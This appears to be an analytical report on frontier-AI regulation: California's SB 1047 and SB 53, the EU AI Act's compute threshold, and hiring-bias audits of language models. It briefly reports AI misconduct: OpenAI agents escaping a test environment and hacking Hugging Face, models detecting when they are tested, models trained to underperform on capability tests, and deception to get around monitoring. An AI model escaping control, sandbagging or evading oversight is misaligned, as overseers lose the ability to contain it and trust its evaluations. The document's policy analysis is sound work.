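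A trajectory analysis is a kind of forecast, so Newsom was asking for better evidence of where capabilities were heading, which is a weaker demand than proof of harm. But he never said what finding would justify a law like SB 1047, and without such a standard a governor can keep asking for more analysis whatever the analysts find. His two objections also conflict. To regulate models by their actual risk, a state has to measure that risk, and SB 1047 would have made developers run and record the necessary tests.

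In a press release from the California State Senate, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped write it. Their involvement shows that informed people were worried, but not how close any model was to causing mass casualties.

Newsom asked a group of researchers to supply the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup, World Labs, that had raised $230 million.

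### How much evidence should a law need?

Li was also one of 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions in society. In the meantime, they supported incident reporting, model testing and monitoring.

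There is a good case for this position. A rule that commits policymakers to one course is hard to reverse, and in the worked example an early rule that prevented only half the damage was never the best option. Research on what AI adds also matters, because restricting a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine already provides won't make anyone safer.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government which waits for evidence will get a skewed sample. Some evidence never becomes public. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but published no account of what had gone wrong. Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a language model not to insult a demographic group while subtler prejudices persist in the words it associates with that group, so an official who counted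 only insults would wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that none is coming. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

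Casper and colleagues also point out that technology companies fund or employ much of the research community that produces the evidence. *A Path* has 17 authors, five of whom had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation.

This part of the case is less convincing. A business interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't refute it. Developers may also gain from making their models look powerful, and safety groups may attract donors with alarming results, so the available evidence could overstate the danger as easily as understate it. The tobacco comparison is also selective. Tobacco companies attacked studies that had already linked smoking to cancer, whereas nobody has yet done much of the research that would settle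 the disputes over AI. And tobacco is a famous example because the doubters were wrong, while a list of feared disasters that never happened would support the opposite conclusion.

Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument when they separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. *Process* rules govern how they do it, as nutrition labeling requirements do. A lack of information can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which produces the missing information. Without a legal duty to document dangers, some companies will avoid doing so, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's memo about a hazard may turn up in court.

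The 15 proposed process measures include registration of models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Proponents answer the objection that these would burden developers by pointing out that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding of them. That doesn't address the burden on small companies that have made no such promises. One of the measures would also let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its rivals'. The most cautious company's practice could then become a legal standard for everyone, turning a process rule into a substantive one.

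Another objection is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their reply is fair as long as the information is accurate, but a badly designed test with an alarming result could also persuade policymakers.

The two groups disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard of evidence for committal policy, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may justify delaying a substantive rule. SB 1047 contained both process rules (audits and incident reports) and a substantive rule (a ban on releasing dangerous models). Neither group said how much evidence would justify such a ban. Casper and colleagues found the blueprint in *A Path* too vague to use, but it could set that threshold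 if it named particular test results and the rule that would follow from each.

### The California Report

Five of the people who wrote *A Path*, including Li and Bommasani, also worked on the study that Newsom had requested. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define evidence broadly to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. They note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

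One of the report's cases is the early internet. Its designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The commercial internet inherited many of the same weaknesses. Another case is ExxonMobil, whose scientists projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. That case supports using forecasts as evidence and making companies disclose their own. But like the tobacco comparison, the report's main cases all involve dangers that proved real, so they can't show how often well-supported warnings turn out to be false.

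The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also reviewed what had changed since the veto nine months earlier. Models had improved greatly at multi-step reasoning, partly because developers had begun to use more computing power when running them, not only when training them. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The evidence had grown even between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June.

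The analysis Newsom wanted was going out of date while his experts wrote it. Much of it came from safety documents that companies had published voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm. They also advised making any threshold easy to revise or replace.

### What SB 53 requires

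Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out these recommendations. An analysis by the California State Assembly described it as much narrower than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
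| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No set standard, but developers must follow their own published plans |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Changes to the computing threshold | By a state agency | By the Legislature, on a state agency's advice |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

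The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To qualify, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escape control. The law does not cover discrimination or most ordinary fraud. Developers must include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, when they calculate training compute.

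A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it decides to release a model. It must review this framework every year and, if it makes a significant change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, which a rule that applied only at release would not cover.

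The law forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. SB 1047 would have covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who discovered a danger outside their duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

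To keep the definitions current, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes by January 2027 and every year after, but only the Legislature can adopt them. This leaves the decision to elected politicians but makes updates slower. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between one year's recommendations and the next.

### How disclosure is meant to become evidence

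A transparency law requires a developer to write down which abilities it would consider dangerous and how it will look for them. The developer then tests each new model and publishes a summary. Later, incident reports reveal dangers that the tests missed, and employees can report what the company left out. Researchers can compare companies with one another and with their past promises, and legislators can use the results to decide whether to pass a stricter law.

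A good test can help officials choose between imposing the full rule and waiting. Suppose they put the chance of a serious danger at 10%, within the range where preparing had the lowest expected loss. A test gives a warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. After a warning, officials should raise their estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%, which is high enough to justify the full rule. Without a warning, they should lower it to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%, which is just low enough to justify waiting.

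Now suppose the developer chooses a weaker test that detects a real danger only 20% of the time. A warning would raise the estimate to about 18%, and no warning would lower it to 9%. Officials should keep preparing in both cases, so the result should not affect their decision. If they mistake this test for the good one, it does harm, because they will stop preparing after a reassuring report even though the chance of danger is still 9%. Newsom had warned that SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security, and selective testing could do the same under SB 53, which lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so even an honest developer may underestimate the danger.

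Redaction can weaken the evidence further. SB 53 lets a developer remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Some redactions are necessary, because a full account of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. But a company also has the strongest incentive to hide its most alarming results. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to the complete safety protocol and audit report on request. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so the Attorney General has to rely on subpoenas or other general powers.

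Even if a developer fully and accurately discloses a grave danger, no official can use SB 53 to stop the release. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vague. The maximum fine for one violation is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since argued that transparency is no longer enough.

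### The law's first year

The state's first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, so most public evidence about the law in 2026 came from companies, campaigners and journalists. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported an early accusation in February about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

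These are accusations, and only the Attorney General can take such a case to court. But they show that part of the law's mechanism works, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had published, and SB 53 made the discrepancy a possible violation of state law.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The attack fell outside the law's definition of an incident, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage alone has to exceed $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did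 not occur in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report some incidents even if no one was injured. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours. The bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would have been less useful, because it did not apply to reasonable testing.

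In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had evidence from its own systems that the law's reporting rules were too narrow, although stricter rules would also bind its competitors.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the suit also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Johnson does not mention SB 53, the state's transparency law, but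 if the allegation is true, California struggled to get the full story even with subpoenas, which are a stronger tool than anything in that law.

Other governments are watching how California enforces the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), co-written by several contributors to the California Report, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois also has a measure on frontier models, SB 315.

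### The proposed ten-year moratorium

While California was drafting SB 53, Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws specific to AI for ten years. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money.

Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and slow the United States in its competition with China. They had a point, particularly about frontier models, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Opponents replied that Congress was offering no national rule to replace the state laws, which included protections for children and for victims of faked intimate images.

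The moratorium would also have prevented states from acting on better evidence unless Congress restored their power to do so. It would have lasted ten years whether progress accelerated or stalled. Even at the slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would double 17 times in that period. The ban would also have blocked state rules against present harms, such as discrimination by automated hiring systems. It would have removed a source of evidence as well, because states can learn from one another's laws only if some state is allowed to enforce them.

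On July 1, 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and senators who favored a moratorium, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, also voted to remove it.

Republican lawmakers tried again in November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed every such federal move since then and contends that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). Congress has clearer authority to override, or *preempt*, them.

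A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). This is better than the moratorium because the audits would produce evidence while state laws are frozen. But over three years, time horizons would still grow 35-fold if they doubled every seven months, and a thousandfold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

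In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (December 2026), Smith judged that the November elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. SB 53 already allows for a partial federal standard. If a federal rule on incident reporting is at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow the federal rule instead.

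## The EU's computing threshold for high-risk general-purpose models

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 later set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's number dates from 2023. Developers have since learned to train more capable models with the same amount of computation and have also bought far more computing power, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models and include ordinary ones.

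### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about how people use AI. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams, though legislators have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Limited-risk systems face transparency rules, and the Act sets no rules for the rest.

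This works when somebody knows what a system is for, but the developer of a large language model doesn't, because customers can use the same model to write a cover letter, rank the applicants or look for flaws in the employer's network. According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, and they responded by adding a parallel set of rules for models. CERRE criticizes the rules' reliance on a single number as a departure from the Act's original neutrality between technologies.

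The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act uses "high risk" for uses of AI and "systemic risk" for models. A recruitment tool built on a frontier model involves both, and the company selling the tool has different duties from the model's developer.

Compute also helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be. Developers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties, and safety duties begin at 10^25 FLOP.

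### What crossing the line triggers

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it has such capabilities.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's drafters expected developers to know early, because large training runs take considerable planning. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

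Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties, although it lacks the legal force of an official technical standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes the Code's commitment to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people who do these jobs must get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

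These duties go further than SB 53's, and the penalties are much larger. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

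A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a company might show that its very large model translates well but does poorly at science and programming. Such evidence is hard to produce before training, when there is no model to test.

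The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria it must consider, which include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, and compute. Pinsent Masons reported that a company that modifies someone else's model can also take on duties if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP.

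The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is one of the few things a regulator can know about a model before it exists. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, describe two ways of estimating it. One starts from the design of the model. A common approximation is

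training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the line.

The other method estimates training compute from the hardware. If a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at an average of 40% of that speed, they will reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. With 100,000 such chips, it would take about three days. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough to tell a frontier model from a small one. But a model near the threshold could come out at 7 × 10^24 by one method and 1.4 × 10^25 by the other.

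In principle, outsiders can check the hardware estimate without seeing the developer's trade secrets, because cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses. But about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign help or voluntary cooperation.

Data on 231 language models also show that larger training runs generally produce models that predict text better. Compute is a fair guide to a model's average score across many tasks, but a poor guide to its performance on any single task. A regulator worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can therefore learn little from its FLOP count beyond that the model deserves a closer look. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute as a first filter, followed by further evaluation. The EU's presumption, which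 either side can overturn, is close to this approach.

### How the number ages

If training becomes more efficient by a factor *g* each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP will take

*C*(*t*) = 10^25 / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. With threefold yearly gains the divisor after three years is 27. The table uses three assumed rates, because nobody knows the true one well. Erben and colleagues point out that experiments to measure it at the frontier are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

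| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute for the same capability after three years | Time until it takes only 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |

In every row, a developer could reproduce the capability lawmakers had in mind with a model well below the systemic-risk threshold. In the last row, the model would fall below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

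The computing threshold can exclude a new model that matches an older one but took less compute to train. Whether this matters depends on the danger. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 and is ordinary three years later no longer qualifies, and neither do newer models that only match it. Excluding them makes sense if society adapts, for instance because defenders are using the same tools to patch software. It makes less sense for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because that help is just as dangerous from a model that took less compute to train.

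Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or 64- to 125-fold over three years. A threshold meant to stay equally close to the frontier would have to rise by as much, while one meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to fall 27-fold under the middle assumption. After three years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 1,700 to 3,400, so the Commission has to decide whether to track the frontier or a fixed level of capability before it revises the number.

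Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the current threshold includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They rely on designation to cover capable models below the new threshold. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest work to the Commission, which would have to find those models and justify designating each one.

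### How many models will cross

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds. They projected that the total supply of computing power for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and estimated the share that would go to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

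| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. Their estimate for 2024 almost exactly matches Epoch AI's count of 24. They also found that their intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted their model to data that included those years.

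The number of models under the Act could be higher or lower than estimated. The database leaves out many less prominent models, but it also includes some that will never go on sale in Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act treats image and video generators as general-purpose. Erben and colleagues made their own forecast for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with intervals running from 25 to 2,007 models.

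Even the lower figures would strain the regulator. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If a thorough evaluation occupied six people for three months, the whole unit could complete 24 a year, fewer than the 32 new models in the median forecast for 2026.

A threshold tied to the frontier would be easier for regulators to staff. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with little change through 2028. But a developer's duties would then depend on its competitors. A company planning a training run could not be sure whether the threshold would move before the run finished, and a leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run.

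### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers who trained models with more computation than that had to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, an early attempt to adjust the threshold to a particular danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

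*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP arbitrary, and neither the US nor the EU published a scientific derivation of its number. The largest known model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The American threshold therefore covered no known model and would have given officials notice of the next generation, while the European threshold already covered four known models.

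A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also cover more models each year. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models above 10^26 trails the number above 10^25 by two years: 24 at the end of 2026 against 23 at the end of 2024, then 47 against 45, and 81 against 77. If the Commission raised its threshold tenfold, as advised, it would delay the growth in the number of models covered by about two years.

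### Compute spent on answers

Both thresholds count only the compute used to develop a model. Developers and users can also improve results by using more compute when the model answers, for example by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts and a computer can check the solutions. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The extra attempts don't change the model's training compute or its legal status.

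Erben and colleagues consider the computing used to run a model outside the scope of a rule for developers, because customers decide how much to use. That is a fair way to assign responsibility, but it means that the threshold cannot represent a single level of capability, since a model's capability varies with the computing its user chooses. Safety tests with a small computing budget may therefore understate what a wealthy user could achieve.

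The boundary between inference and training is also blurred, because a model generates many answers during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly contributes to updating the model. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, is harder to account for. A developer may keep only one sample in ten or one in a hundred and reuse it for several models, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of the compute to count towards each model.

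They also say that compute thresholds would become useless if companies could keep improving the same base model with additional training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in the growth of training compute, but the recent gains in reasoning without larger training runs are at least a step in that direction.

### What could replace the number

Capability tests are the obvious alternative to the computing threshold, since the Act is supposed to regulate capability. They would include small models that are efficient enough to be highly capable, and exclude large models that perform poorly. However, they cannot give warning before training, and their results vary with the wording of questions and the effort put into drawing out a model's abilities. A developer that wants to avoid regulation can also train its model to do badly on the tests. Combining many tests into one score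 makes this harder, but a model with one dangerous skill may still get a low score if its other results are mediocre.

A threshold based on spending has fewer advantages than it appears to have. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $7 million by one 2024 estimate, and the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $2.8 million after three years, so a fixed spending limit would allow about two and a half times as much compute. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments.

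The size of the developer is easier to check, and SB 53 uses revenue to spare small companies its heavier duties. Revenue is a sensible way to decide who can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a small laboratory can release a model that anyone may download. Another study for the Commission's research center proposes counting users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A user count would suit harms that grow with use, such as the spread of false information, but would help little against a weapon that needs only one user. The count is also unknown until after release.

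Regular reviews would keep compute as the criterion but update the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, supported by continuous monitoring. The compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles in six months, so each review would have to account for that growth when setting the threshold. Because training takes two to six months, they also suggest that regulators publish the range they expect for future thresholds, so that developers aren't surprised by a change partway through a run.

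Of these options, combining review of the threshold with capability tests looks best. Developers would have to report early if their models exceeded the compute threshold, and the Commission would then use test results to decide which models keep the full duties. The Act already allows for most of this, but the approach depends on the Commission using its power to revise the threshold and having enough staff to judge the tests.

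### The threshold in late 2026

The European Commission always expected to revise the threshold. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models. Bertuzzi and Comte reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025) that France asked for an update before the model rules began to apply in August 2025. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September.

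In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Legislators amended the Act that spring, but the official text of July 27, six days before enforcement began, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

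Enforcement has gone ahead with the old computing threshold. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which SB 53 did not cover, was reportable under European law, but that similar incidents in future might not be.

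The exact threshold has not been tested much, because the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be covered at either 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations. It matters most for smaller developers with older or more efficient models. The Commission will have to decide whether any of those models above the threshold are harmless and whether any below it are dangerous.

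## Hiring tests that ask whether bias shrinks as models improve

A more capable AI model might discriminate less, because it can better assess what a résumé says and so rely less on the applicant's name. Researchers can test this in hiring by giving a model the same résumé under different names and comparing its decisions. In simple tests, newer models have mostly lost the preference for White and male applicants that an older one showed. Some favor Black and female applicants instead, particularly when the test is more realistic. Even a fairer model can do more harm in total if employers use it for many more decisions.

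### Measuring a disparity

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who reach the next stage. Suppose a screening program recommends 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, a difference of 15 percentage points. The ratio between them, which US regulators call the *impact ratio*, is 0.75. Under the regulators' "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of *adverse impact* if the difference is too large to attribute to chance. This difference is large enough, because a standard test gives a score of 3.0, above the usual cutoff of 1.96. With the same rates but only 20 applicants in each group, the score would be 0.95, and the disparity could easily be due to chance.

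The same gap in callback rates can look small as a difference and large as a ratio. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a well-known 2004 experiment in which American employers called back applicants with distinctively White names about 3.2 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Because employers called back few applicants, that gap meant 50% more callbacks for White names.

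Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so a disparity in selection rates does not by itself show that race or sex caused it. An audit with matched résumés removes this problem by using résumés that are identical except for the name or another sign of identity. But it measures how a model treats invented applicants, which may differ from what happens to real ones.

### Two studies from 2024

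In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested what language models associated with African Americans, either by naming the group or by only using their dialect. Recent models such as GPT-4 linked the named group with words like "brilliant", but linked speakers of the dialect with words like "lazy" and with less prestigious jobs. Larger models showed less overt prejudice against the named group, but no less covert prejudice against speakers of the dialect.

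Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington studied résumé ranking in the same year. They used three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and ranked résumés by how closely their numbers matched those of a job description. The models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests, according to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), and the bias was most extreme against Black men. The models favored female names in only 11.1% of cases. Both figures measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was. Embedding models also work differently from the chatbots in later audits, so comparing the two cannot establish a trend.

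### A preference that changed direction

Gao and colleagues provide better evidence of a trend because they gave 14 chat models the same test. For about 6,000 real job postings, they created pairs of applicants who had the same education and work history but different names. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. In the race test, which had 24,024 pairs per model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points.

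None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White applicants. Nine favored Black applicants, although two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The table lists six of the 14 models, roughly from oldest to newest. Positive numbers mean the model favored White or male applicants, and negative numbers mean it favored Black or female ones.

| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
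|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |

The gender gap does not decline steadily toward zero. Claude 3 Haiku's is three times as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained models to behave well, and that later training brought some of them closer to neutral. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, and the older pattern rests on a single model. If the explanation is right, the improvement came from a choice by developers rather than from greater capability, and another choice could reverse it.

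### What changes in a realistic test

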